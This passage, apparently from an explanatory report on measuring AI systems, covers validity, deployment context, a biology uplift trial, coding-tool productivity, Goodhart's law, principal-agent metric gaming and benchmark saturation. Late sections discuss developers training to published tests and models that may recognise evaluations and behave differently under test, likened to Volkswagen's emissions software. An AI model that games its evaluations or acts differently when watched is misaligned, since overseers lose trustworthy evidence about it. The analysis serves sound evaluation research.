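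The company can then check whether scores depend on things that shouldn't matter. On MMLU, for instance, newer models lost nearly all their lead when researchers stopped showing them the answer options. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), which is about comparing how often attacks on AI systems succeed, argues that applying the same measurement procedure to every system is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid measurement. For example, if the company's marking software looks for the words "you are covered", it will treat every model alike but underrate a model that writes "your policy includes this".

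To check predictive validity, the company needs test scores and later results for the same models or the same kinds of question. Piloting two models gives it only two data points, which is too few to learn much from. It could instead check whether staff accept more drafts on the kinds of question where a model scored well. With 20 kinds of question it would have 20 data points, but these would only show whether the test distinguishes easy kinds from hard ones for that model. A test might do this well and still rank models badly. If the company pilots only models that score above 80%, the link between scores and results will probably look weaker than it would across all models, because the piloted models' scores are so similar.

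Neither kind of validity guarantees the other. The length of a draft might predict whether busy staff accept it, but length doesn't measure quality, and the prediction could fail if a vendor changes how its model writes. A test can also measure knowledge accurately but predict results poorly, because something other than knowledge limits what people achieve.

### How the context of use changes the measure

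What holds people back depends on where they work. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes a way to find this out before choosing metrics. The method was developed as part of FRAME, the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation at Virginia State University. Evaluators interview the people who will choose, use, oversee or be affected by an AI system, and read policies and logs. They record what these people care about, how the work is done now, and how the system could plausibly lead to good or bad results. The result is a Context Brief, a document that links each concern to a defined quality and to possible indicators of it.

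Holmes and colleagues illustrate this with a publicly owned rail operator that wants to use AI to screen job applicants. The operator has 1,000 employees and recruits controllers for safety-critical posts in 20 regions under time pressure. The system ranks applicants, and HR staff question a chatbot about them. Someone testing the ranking alone might check how well it agrees with experts' opinions of the applicants. But the ranking also determines whose application the staff see first, and staff who are short of time may just take those at the top. Evaluators have to observe how far down the list the staff read, and whether good candidates further down get interviews, to learn whether this happens. The same ranking would matter much less at a company with five applicants per post, where staff read every application anyway.

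Holmes and colleagues expect that evaluators who skip this step will credit or blame the model for effects of the workflow, rely on proxies that gradually stop tracking what they stand for, and base decisions on metrics with no stable relationship to the consequences.

The rail example shows a weakness in the method. One concern is whether the tool saves staff time or creates rework, and the corresponding construct is "productivity". The question is closer to something observable, so it would be a mistake to keep only the label. The example also illustrates the method but does not test it, so we do not yet know whether organisations that write Context Briefs make better decisions.

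### Biology benchmarks and novices in a laboratory

By 2025, leading language models were outperforming experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, protocol design and troubleshooting. This worried governments and AI developers, because a model with such abilities might help a novice make a virus. But the benchmarks consist of short tasks on a computer, and they don't test manual skill or whether a novice would know what to ask.

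Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this link with a randomised trial. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The core tasks, in order, were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. One group of 76 could use the internet, and the other 77 could also use the frontier models that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered in mid-2025. The researchers chose these models for their scores on relevant biology benchmarks and ran them without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

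Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). Someone who had seen only the benchmark scores would have had little reason to expect this result.

However, the trial doesn't show that language models made no difference. So few people finished that the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. A trial needs roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%. Hong and colleagues therefore used a statistical model to pool the results of all five tasks in the trial (the core three, an easier one on handling liquids, and one on measuring RNA). They estimated that people with language models were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis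 was post hoc, so it is weaker evidence than their preregistered result, but it uses much more of the data.

The intermediate steps help to show where things went wrong. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the group with language models reached the step. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of this group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other, and they did so about six days sooner. In the DNA assembly task, however, people who used the models placed their first orders sooner but were no more likely to order the right things, because the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Poor lab skills were therefore only part of the problem. The models themselves performed worse on this task than their benchmark scores suggested, at least when novices were asking the questions.

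How reassuring the result is depends on the decision it informs. It is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not let most novices complete this work in eight weeks. But a regulator could not use it to rule out a doubling of the success rate, because a ratio of 2 lies well inside the interval. Newer models may also help novices more.

### Code written and software released

In software development, the gains from AI tools shrink at each stage between writing code and releasing a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

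One study estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone. Developers who adopted all three wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. Their commits (saved bundles of related changes) rose by 180%, the number of projects they worked on by 50%, and releases by 30%. New apps also became more common on most of the four app marketplaces in the study, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch didn't rise on any of them.

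Demirer and colleagues attribute this pattern to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing changes. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model shows how strong this constraint is. Let A be the amount of code and H the amount of human review, both starting at 1 and with equal weight. With an elasticity of 0.25, finished output is

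Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If A rises to 2.8 and H stays at 1, Y rises only to 1.24. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise Y only to 1.26. If the company also doubles its reviewing, so that H is 2, Y rises to 2.27. A manager who tracks only commits would see the same 180% increase with or without the extra reviewing.

The study is observational, so unmeasured differences between adopters and their matches could account for some of the effects, although the two groups followed similar trends before adoption. It has little information about software quality and doesn't cover programs that companies write for their own use. A 30% rise in releases may well be worth the price of the tools, but the 180% figure would be a poor basis for forecasting how many more products a company would ship.

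### A metric that depends on the time people have

A shortage of reviewers can also change which AI system is best. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis* (Ish, Ettinger and Ferris, 2021), a report for the research organisation RAND, describes an analyst who receives 10,000 images a day, only ten of them useful, and has time to review 100. Without help, she finds one useful image every ten days on average.

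Suppose she can choose between two systems that flag images as useful. System 1 is 98% accurate. It flags 62% of the useful images and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, which makes about 206 flags a day, six of them correct. If she reviews 100 of them, she will find about three useful images. System 2 is 99% accurate, but it flags only 10% of the useful images, so she will find about one. The more accurate system is about a third as useful to her. Accuracy is a bad metric here because nearly all the images are useless, so a system that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate.

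She would do better to compare systems by how many useful images she will find. Let N be the number of images that arrive, U the number that are useful, F the number that the system flags, and T the number of flagged images that are useful. If she reviews M images, starting with the flagged ones, she can expect to find

M × T/F when M is at most F, and

T + (M − F) × (U − T)/(N − F) when M is larger.

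The answer depends on M, the number of images the analyst can review in a working day. System 1 happens to beat System 2 however many she reviews. But Ish and colleagues point out that the order of two systems can change with review capacity, and their formula makes it easy to construct an example. Suppose one system flags 50 images, four of them useful, and another flags 300, nine of them useful.

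| Images reviewed per day | Useful images found with the cautious system | Useful images found with the generous system |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 300 | 4.2 | 9.0 |

The cautious system is better unless the analyst can review more than about 135 images a day, so the agency can't decide which to buy by testing the systems alone. Many systems also let operators adjust how readily the system flags images. Under fairly mild assumptions, Ish and colleagues show that the best setting flags exactly as many images as the analyst can review. If a budget cut halves her reviewing time, the agency should adjust the system and test it again, even though neither the system nor the images have changed.

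The calculation simplifies her work by treating every image as either useful or useless, and by assuming that she can't tell which without opening it. It also doesn't measure whether the agency achieves its real purpose. Ish and colleagues explain that an advertiser can put a price on its system's decisions, since a wasted advert loses what the advertiser paid for it and a successful one earns the profit on the sale minus that cost. Nobody can say with confidence how much one missed report harms national security. Ish and colleagues chose to count useful images found because that measure is closer to the agency's purpose than accuracy is, and they could still calculate it. It seems sensible for other buyers, too, to measure the last step at which they can detect a change and attribute it to the system, even though that step is often some way short of the outcome they want.

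### The case against outcome measures

Measuring outcomes is slow and takes a lot of participants' time. Hong and colleagues' trial would have used almost 24,000 hours if everyone had attended every session, and it was still too small to detect a doubling in the main result. The last session was in August 2025 and the paper is dated February 2026, so readers learned about models that were already several months old. A developer who releases a new model every few months can't run such a trial for each one.

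Outcomes also have many causes. If fewer customers write to the insurance company twice, the reason may be the new model, a clearer claims form or a winter with few storms. Assigning questions at random solves most of this problem in a pilot, but it is hard to do once a whole company has changed how it works. ALSSA advises analysts to look for evidence against their first explanation. For example, if an enemy shoots at stealth aircraft more often, analysts should check whether it is tracking the aircraft in some other way before they conclude that its radars have improved.

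A more basic objection is that any criterion fixed in advance can be the wrong one. Rear Admiral Robert R. Monroe, who commanded the US Navy's operational test force, made this argument at a conference in September 1976, in a passage reproduced in Acquisition Talk's *Problems with measures of effectiveness for test & evaluation*. Monroe was willing to test anything without measures of effectiveness, and warned that they "can easily produce the wrong answer if you over-concentrate on them". For example, the specification for an eight-inch naval gun might require it to fire ten rounds a minute over 30,000 yards, but he didn't much care whether it fired eight or twelve. He wanted to know how many hits each gun scored per minute, how early the hits came, and who was still afloat afterwards.

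The example is an argument against relying on specifications, which are measures of performance, whereas "who is still afloat" is a very direct measure of effectiveness. Monroe also proposed replacing a requirement that a missile run for 30 hours between failures with a requirement that 80% of the missiles still work fully after ten typical flights under an aircraft's wing. The new requirement is just as fixed and numerical, but both a commander and a decision-maker in the Pentagon can see what it means.

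Acquisition Talk, a blog on defence procurement, takes the objection further. It notes that most weapons do several jobs, that no common scale exists for comparing the results, and that a fixed list of measures can exclude a system that users want and that beats their existing equipment in many ways. It would rank measures below the collective judgement of experienced operators and testers.

This is reasonable for criteria that nobody could have foreseen, but users' judgement needs checking too. During Hong and colleagues' trial, the people without language models became more convinced that the models would have helped them, while the people who had the models came to think they were helping less. Asking only the first group would have given a misleading answer. It seems better to set the measures first, then let experienced users argue that the measures missed something and have them describe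 what they saw.

### When a performance measure is enough

Sometimes a performance measure is already well established as a predictor of the outcome. A company choosing transcription software may be able to rely on word error rate without running a trial. Relying on a performance measure is also fairly safe when nothing else that affects the outcome changes. If the insurance company replaces one version of a model with the next, and the staff, the questions and the style of the drafts stay the same, a higher score on its 1,000 questions will probably mean more accepted drafts.

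A performance measure can also be enough to reject a system, as in the insurance company's first screening of six models, but only if it tests an ability that the outcome requires. A chatbot that does badly at competition mathematics may still write good letters about storm damage.

Waiting for rare and serious harms to happen is not an acceptable way to measure them. The company's chief risk officer shouldn't let a model send unchecked replies and use the resulting lawsuits to learn how often it makes false promises. Testers who try to provoke false promises measure performance, but they provide better evidence for deciding whether replies need checking, provided that they look for promises customers could also get from the model.

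Small, reversible decisions rarely justify measuring effectiveness as well as performance. If an employee wants to try a different model for summarising her own notes, a wrong choice wastes an afternoon. She can pick a model with good scores and switch to another if she doesn't like the summaries.

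## When the measured party works to the metric

The insurance company has so far chosen its measures as if nobody would respond to them. But a vendor who learns that the contract depends on staff minutes per reply may shorten its model's drafts. Shorter drafts help if the originals were padded, but they harm customers if the vendor cuts the paragraph on how to appeal. Staff who distrust the tool may also spend longer than necessary checking its drafts. Either response changes what the company can conclude from the number of minutes per reply.

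### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

The economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in 1975, in work on monetary policy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes his remark that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people know Goodhart's law in a shorter form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Suppose a central bank notices that prices rise faster after the money supply grows quickly. If it sets targets for the money supply, banks may find ways to lend that don't count towards the target, and the central bank can then no longer use the money supply to predict inflation.

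The psychologist Donald Campbell independently reached a similar conclusion in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). He argued that the more people rely on a social indicator for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Goodhart's law is about a number that stops being informative, while Campbell's also covers the work itself getting worse. If a school drills its pupils for an exam, its results may look too good and its pupils may learn less.

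Neither law holds every time. Researchers tuned image classifiers to ImageNet for almost ten years, and the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed on a new test. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) offers one explanation of why pressure on a metric sometimes does little harm. It analyses the equation

M = G + ξ,

where M is the measure, G the goal and ξ the discrepancy between them. If the discrepancies follow a normal distribution, people who select for M still get more of G, though less than M suggests. For example, if G and ξ are independent, both normal and equally variable, a model that scores 20 points above average is on average only 10 points better.

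The result is much worse when extreme discrepancies are more common than extreme values of the goal. A higher M can then go with a lower G among the top scores. For example, suppose 990 of 1,000 models score between 40 and 80, matching their ability, while the other ten have an ability of 50 but score 95 because they trained on leaked questions. The benchmark ranks almost all the models correctly, but anyone who picks one of the top ten gets a weak model.

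Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which a metric can fail under pressure.

- **Regressional:** the metric is an imperfect measure of the goal, so selecting for it also selects for other things. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone.
- **Extremal:** the metric tracks the goal over the usual range but not at the extremes. A clinic may do no harm by cutting appointments from 30 minutes to 20, but it will if it cuts them to two.
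- **Causal:** the metric and the goal go together, but raising one doesn't raise the other. Informative answers tend to be long, so a model that learns to write long answers may get higher marks without writing better ones, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) explains.
- **Adversarial:** someone manipulates the metric on purpose. An ambulance service might record a nine-minute response as a seven-minute one.

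These failures need different remedies. A statistician can correct for the regressional kind by discounting high scores, but someone manipulating the metric may respond by inflating the score further.

### One metric with two uses

*Performance Measurement in Military Operations* (Blanken and Lepore, 2015) models how to choose a metric when the people being measured may work to it. A principal, such as a defence minister, gives an operation to an agent, such as a field commander. (Economists call anyone who acts on another person's behalf an agent.) She has to choose among imperfect metrics, and her choice affects both what he does and what she learns. A metric can be good for guiding his actions but bad for informing her, or the reverse.

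In their example, the operation's value to the principal depends on whether the enemy is weak or strong and whether the commander attacks directly or indirectly.

| | Weak enemy | Strong enemy |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct attack** | 20 | 2 |
| **Indirect attack** | 0 | 5 |

Her goal is a value of 10. The commander should attack a weak enemy directly and a strong one indirectly, but only the direct attack on a weak enemy reaches the goal. So she wants him to choose the right attack, and she also wants to know whether the enemy is weak.

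Suppose the commander knows how strong the enemy is, while the principal sees only a score. If the score were the value itself, he would choose the right attack each time, and she could tell from a score of 20 or 5 which enemy he faced. Usually, though, the score has to be something easier to count. The three metrics below, with invented scores, show what can happen when the commander cares only about his score.

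| Metric | Direct, weak | Direct, strong | Indirect, weak | Indirect, strong | What the commander does | What the principal can infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy losses for each of his own | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Chooses the right attack against either enemy | Nothing about the enemy: the score is always 3, and the value is 20 or 5 |
| Ground taken (square miles) | 40 | 10 | 5 | 5 | Always attacks directly | The enemy's strength: 40 means a value of 20, and 10 means a value of 2 |
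| Enemy dead | 100 | 100 | 30 | 30 | Always attacks directly | Nothing about the enemy: the score is always 100, and the value is 20 or 2 |

Judging the commander by the loss ratio gives him good incentives but doesn't show the principal how the war is going. Ground taken shows her exactly how it is going, but rewarding it leads him to waste his strength against a strong enemy. Counting the dead is bad both for guiding him and for informing her.

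The loss ratio gets the best out of the commander, but whether the principal should use it depends on what she can do with information. Suppose weak and strong enemies are equally likely, each season of fighting uses up resources worth 10, and she can stop after any season. With the loss ratio, an average season yields 12.5 − 10 = 2.5, and she carries on because she never learns anything that would make her stop. With ground taken, the first season yields only 11 − 10 = 1 on average, but she learns whether the enemy is weak. She then continues only if it is, which gains a net 10 half the time, or 5 on average. Over two seasons, ground taken yields 6 and the loss ratio 5, and the difference grows with each further season.

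So a sensible principal may choose a metric that she knows will mislead her agent. Blanken and Lepore show that uncertainty about either the environment or the kind of agent she has can lead her to do this. If she thinks the commander will probably do what is right whatever his score, she has less reason to worry about what the metric gives him an incentive to do. She may then choose an informative metric and find out too late that he was trying to raise his score.

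### Why an unsure principal is too optimistic

Their second result is that a principal who is unsure whether the agent is chasing the metric will be too optimistic. Suppose the metric is the count of enemy dead. A loyal commander, who ignores his score, gets 100 against a weak enemy and 30 against a strong one, while a commander who chases the metric gets 100 against both. A principal who sees a score of 100 has to guess which commander she has.

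Let w be the chance that the enemy is weak and q the chance that the commander is loyal. After a score of 100, the chance that the enemy is weak is

w / (w + (1 − w)(1 − q)).

If w is 0.4 and q is 0.5, this is 0.4/0.7, or 0.57. She therefore expects a value of 0.57 × 20 + 0.43 × 2 = 12.3, which is above her goal. But if the commander is chasing the metric without her knowing, his score of 100 is no evidence about the enemy, and the expected value is actually 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 2 = 9.2, which is below her goal.

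The mistake in this example requires three conditions. The agent must be chasing the metric, the principal must think he might not be, and the agent must be able to get the same high score in bad circumstances that a loyal agent gets only in good ones. If the principal measured ground taken, the third condition would fail, because a score of 10 would reveal that the agent was chasing the metric.

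Her reasoning is sound. Across many commanders, half of them loyal, her estimate of 12.3 would be right on average, because it would be too pessimistic about the loyal ones and too optimistic about the rest. But being right on average is little help to someone who has one commander, or who reads the scores of one AI developer.

### Body counts in Vietnam

Blanken and Lepore apply the model to the body count in Vietnam. The enemy was hard to find and seldom held a front line, and American commanders judged progress partly by how many enemy soldiers their units reported killing. A unit could raise this number by seeking out battles, counting dead civilians as soldiers or making up bodies, whether or not South Vietnam was becoming safer. Officials in Washington were unsure how strong the enemy was and how far to trust the reports. Units could report high counts whether the war was going well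 or badly, so an official who gave the reports some credit was likely to be too hopeful.

They contrast this with the Second World War, where measurement caused less trouble, probably in part because armies fought along fronts. A map of the front gives a fair idea of who is winning, and a general who tries to move the front forward is usually doing what his government wants, so the two uses of the metric rarely conflict.

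These cases illustrate the model but do not test it. The two wars differed in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of a metric, and everyone now knows how they ended. Kristian Knus Larsen also interprets this history differently. He argues in a thesis on performance measurement in war that politicians used measurements to show the media and the public that a war was going well, and that military commands used them partly to evade political interference. If he is right, a more informative metric might not have helped much, because some of the people asking for numbers wanted to present them to an audience rather than use them to make decisions.

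### Waiting times in English hospitals

English hospitals provide better evidence, because other parts of the United Kingdom ran similar health services without the same targets. From 2001 the government gave each trust (an organisation that runs hospitals, ambulances or other services) a public rating of up to three stars. The rating combined about 50 kinds of target, including a few key ones such as those for waiting times. Managers of trusts that did badly could lose their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examined the results up to 2004.

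Reported performance improved greatly. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. Before the ratings, some ambulance trusts reached only 40% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. By 2003 even the worst trust reached nearly 70%, against a target of 75%. By March 2003 almost nobody waiting for a planned admission in England had waited more than a year, compared with 10% of those waiting in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

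Trusts also gamed the targets, in several ways:

- A third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. In a graph of such a trust's response times, the number of calls jumps at eight minutes instead of falling gradually.
- Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside the emergency department until staff could be sure of seeing them within four hours. Ambulances waiting in the queue could not answer other calls.
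- Surveys of doctors found that hospitals widely drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations during the period in which officials measured emergency waits.
- Nine trusts had adjusted their waiting lists inappropriately, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Some of the adjustments came from junior staff following incorrect procedures, and others looked deliberate.
- One hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years.

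In the studies Bevan and Hood reviewed, the share of trusts that gamed the targets ranged from 7% to 33%. They concluded that nobody knew how much of the reported improvement was real, partly because the government had never audited the data systematically.

Still, emergency waits do seem to have become shorter. Official figures for 2004–05 put 96% of patients within the four-hour limit, while only 77% of patients in an independent survey said they had been, so the official figure was apparently much too high. But the survey's own figure had been 69% two years earlier, and patients had no reason to flatter the hospitals. Carol Propper and colleagues, who compared England with Scotland, also found that waits fell under the targets. The targets probably did a lot to shorten waits, while also making reporting less honest and harming some of the care they didn't measure.

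### Rewarding only what is measurable

The eye hospital moved effort from a task without a target to a task with one, so it did not need to falsify anything. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled this in 1991 with an agent who has several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure well. If the tasks compete for the agent's time, a stronger reward for the measurable one means the agent gives up more by spending time on the others. The principal may then do better with a weak reward or a fixed salary.

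Suppose a teacher divides her week between x hours of exam practice and y hours of teaching pupils to think for themselves, and the benefit to the pupils is √(xy), so that they need some of each. On a fixed salary she works 36 hours and splits them evenly, for a benefit of 18. With a bonus for exam results she works 44 hours, 40 of them on exam practice, and the benefit is √(40 × 4), or about 12.6. She works 22% more and her pupils gain 30% less. (If the unmeasured task were worth little, or if she had been doing almost nothing on her fixed salary, the bonus could be worth paying.)

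Adding more measures does not fully solve this problem. According to Bevan and Hood's summary of the 1991 paper, results will be seriously distorted whether there are a few good measures or many poor ones. The star ratings support this, as they covered about 50 kinds of target and still missed important parts of hospital care. One study found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the clinical quality of its adult intensive care.

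### AI developers and their evaluators

A developer with a limited training budget is in much the same position as the teacher. If buyers and investors look at mathematics scores, the developer has a reason to spend money on mathematics that it might have spent on an ability nobody tests. It can do this by training on the test task, without using any leaked questions.

Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe this as a game between an evaluator and a developer in *Strategic Evaluation*. The evaluator acts for society and wants a model that does well on all the tasks people care about, weighted by how much each matters. It knows only some of these tasks, and the developer may know others from its own private tests. The evaluator first announces how it will choose tasks and compute the score. The developer then trains a model to get the best score it can, and the evaluator runs the test.

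If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer has no incentive to work on anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can fix this in general. Whenever the evaluator is unaware of some tasks, the model with the best score may not be the best model for society.

They analyse an alternative in which the evaluator draws a task at random from a set the developer can't see. The developer's best response is then to do well on every task it thinks might come up, in proportion to how likely it thinks each one is. These can include tasks the evaluator doesn't have. A small example shows how much depends on the developer's beliefs. Suppose mathematics and refusing dangerous requests matter equally, and the developer can achieve any scores m and s for which m² + s² is at most 1.

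| The developer's belief about the test | Mathematics score | Refusal score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is certain to be mathematics | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 90% chance of mathematics, 10% of refusals | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Equal chances | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

An evaluator with no test of refusals could still get the result in the last row if the developer believed that it had one. But this works only until the developer has seen enough rounds of testing to notice that refusals never come up. Truong and colleagues derive a limit on society's loss after t rounds, when the evaluator reveals k tasks a round and doesn't correct gaps in its tests:

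loss ≤ 4B × kt / (kt + N).

Here N is the number of tasks that matter and B is the largest difference possible between two models on any task. With 400 tasks in all, an evaluator who reveals 32 a round reaches half of the maximum after 12.5 rounds, while one who reveals four takes 100 rounds. This is an upper limit, so the actual loss may be much smaller. But fewer tasks make the score noisier. The standard error with four tasks is almost three times as large as with 32, so a buyer may not be able to tell two similar models apart.

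The evaluator can slow or reverse the loss by finding out what its tests miss, for instance from users' reports of failures, and changing the mix of tasks. In simulations with such corrections, the loss rose at first and then fell. It was greatest when the evaluator revealed many tasks and rarely corrected the mix, which is how many benchmarks work by default. In practice, corrections are slow. HELM, a public collection of language model benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years.

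The simulations used real answers from 48 AI systems to construct the tasks, but the developers were imaginary. The simulations therefore check that the mathematics behaves as expected, but can't show how a real laboratory would respond to a secret test or what it believes about the evaluator's plans.

*Strategic Evaluation* treats the developer as the only party that responds. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026), in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, argue that the model can respond too. They compare AI evaluation with Volkswagen's emissions tests. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency learned that Volkswagen's engineers had written software that detected a test and changed how the car ran until the test ended. A developer could do something similar on purpose, but Gasser and colleagues think a model could also come to behave differently under test without anyone intending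 it. They cite evidence that leading models can sometimes recognise an evaluation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) judged the models in its experiments too weak to manipulate a metric, and warned that its findings might not hold for stronger ones.

Gasser and colleagues go further and write that nothing stands between an evaluation and the model's adaptation to it, which seems too strong. Testing a model doesn't usually change it. A developer has to use the results, or similar tasks, in further training, so an evaluator can slow the adaptation by keeping both from the developer. Secrecy is less useful if the model can already recognise tests in general, since it doesn't need to have seen this one.

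### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to attach low stakes to the measures the principal most needs for information. The minister in the example could reward the commander for his loss ratio and record ground taken without rewarding it. The insurance company could pay its vendor a flat fee and keep its own count of customers who write again. A public body could run diagnostic tests on new models and promise not to use the results in release decisions.

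Such a promise is hardest to keep when it matters most. The public body can hardly ignore a diagnostic test showing that a model helps people build weapons, and developers know this. Keeping the stakes low also means losing the improvement that targets can produce. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland did not punish hospitals for long waits, and their reported waits did not generally improve. This remedy is therefore more useful to a principal who wants to monitor performance than to one who wants to improve it.

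When the stakes have to be high, the principal can keep the details of a check secret or choose them at random. Bevan and Hood compare this to speed cameras. Drivers may know where the cameras are, but not which ones are working or what speed sets them off. They suggest that officials publish the procedure in advance and the details only afterwards. Hospitals were able to draft in extra staff for the measured week only because they knew which week it was.

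The case of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who killed at least 215 patients, shows why it can matter to keep the threshold for an alarm secret. A statistical method applied to old records would have identified him in 1988. But Bevan and Hood think that if he had known the threshold, he would probably have killed few enough patients to stay below it.

How often a random check has to take place depends on the penalty. Let G be what a vendor gains by gaming a test, L what it loses if the buyer finds out, p the chance of a check and d the chance that a check detects the gaming. Gaming doesn't pay if

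p × d × L > G.

If a vendor would gain $100,000 by gaming an evaluation and lose $1 million if caught, and a check detects half of all gaming, the buyer must check more than 20% of the time to deter it. If the loss is only $200,000, even checking every time is barely enough. A regulator who can impose only small fines may get little from random checks unless the checks are very good at detecting gaming.

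When test questions are secret, outsiders can't find errors in them, and a developer that fails can't easily tell whether the result was fair. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that private benchmarks can reduce public accountability. An evaluator can publish old questions once it has replaced them so that others can check its past work, but developers also learn from them what kind of question to expect.

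The principal can also have the measuring done by someone who gains nothing from a good score. Much of the data behind the star ratings came from the trusts themselves. Auditors who spot-checked 41 trusts in 2002 found errors in at least one indicator at 19 of them and deliberate misreporting at three. An evaluator who is formally separate from the developer may still want the developer to score well. Soviet supervisors often knowingly let factories game their figures because the supervisors' own superiors judged them by the same figures. The British government may also have preferred not to look too closely at figures that made its policy look successful.

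Gasser and colleagues therefore recommend several evaluators with different incentives. For an AI model, these could be a public institute, a large customer and an academic group that builds its reputation by finding faults. This costs more and takes longer, and each evaluator needs access that the developer may not want to give. The evaluators may also disagree, in which case the decision-maker has to know enough to judge between them. Visits are also useful, because inspectors can hear things that no one would put in a report. Research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia found that inspectors got a useful tip from a staff member on nearly every visit.

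Another remedy is to pair each measure with a second one that would get worse if somebody gamed the first. The English government could have counted delayed follow-up appointments alongside waits for new ones. The insurance company already plans to record both staff minutes per reply and the share of customers who write again within 14 days, so a vendor who saves time by leaving things out of replies should do badly on the second measure. Gasser and colleagues suggest that an organisation using hiring software might track how well it identifies suitable candidates, whether it selects different groups at equal rates, and whether it works as well in new settings.

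To pair measures well, the principal has to guess how the agent might cheat, and she will miss some ways. She also has to decide what to do when one measure improves and the other gets worse. Combining them into a single score makes that decision look automatic, but it lets the agent offset a loss on one with a gain on the other. Each additional measure also takes time to collect and gives the agent something else to game.

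Since none of these remedies lasts indefinitely, Gasser and colleagues propose giving every major evaluation framework an expiry date, after which nobody could rely on it until someone had checked that it still measured what it was meant to measure. That check needs evidence from outside the test, such as failures in actual use. They cite a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that methods for monitoring AI systems after release were still underdeveloped. Replacing tests frequently also makes it harder to compare this year's models with last year's. An evaluator can reduce this problem by running the old and new tests on the same models for a while, if it is willing to pay for both.

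## Checking a benchmark for saturation, faulty items and gaming

Most people who choose an AI system start with public benchmarks rather than secret or random tests of their own. Developers have had time to prepare for these benchmarks, which may also contain mistakes. Before giving a benchmark score any weight, a decision-maker should check that the benchmark still separates the systems she is comparing, that its items are correct, and that a system can't get the score without having the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

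### Whether the benchmark still separates the systems

A benchmark is saturated when its top systems score near its ceiling and nobody can tell them apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, express this as a number between 0 and 1, the saturation index. They take the best score s₁ and the fifth-best score s₅, and compare the gap between them with the gap that chance could produce. The standard error of the gap is

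SE = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m ),

where m is the effective number of items. The index is then

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE.

An index near 1 means the gap is small compared with chance variation. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation low between 0.01 and 0.3, high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9.

They set m to √n rather than the obvious choice, the number of items n, because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with m = n the largest ones would look unsaturated almost regardless of their scores. This choice matters a lot. Suppose the best model on a 500-item benchmark scores 95% and the fifth-best 93%.

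| Effective number of items | Standard error of the gap | R | Saturation index | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √500, or about 22 | 7.1 points | 0.28 | 0.92 | Very high |
| 500 | 1.5 points | 1.33 | 0.17 | Low |

The same scores can be labeled "very high" or "low" saturation depending on the number of items used. When Akhtar and colleagues switched their 60 benchmarks to the full number of items, only 18.3% kept their label. The benchmarks' ranking by saturation changed much less (rank correlation 0.92). So the index is useful for comparing benchmarks, but a label means little unless the reader knows which setting was used.

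A benchmark with a "low" label may still not separate the top models. A gap is statistically significant at the usual 95% level only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, which corresponds to an index of about 0.02 or less. In the example, the gap between the first and fifth models could be due to chance even with all 500 items counted.

With the reduced sample size, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly or very highly saturated. Age and the number of test items were the most consistent predictors. Among benchmarks released in the past two years, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though this difference is not statistically significant by itself. Benchmarks with more items had a lower index, partly because a larger n shrinks the standard error used in the formula. A benchmark's citation count made no clear difference once the analysis adjusted for age.

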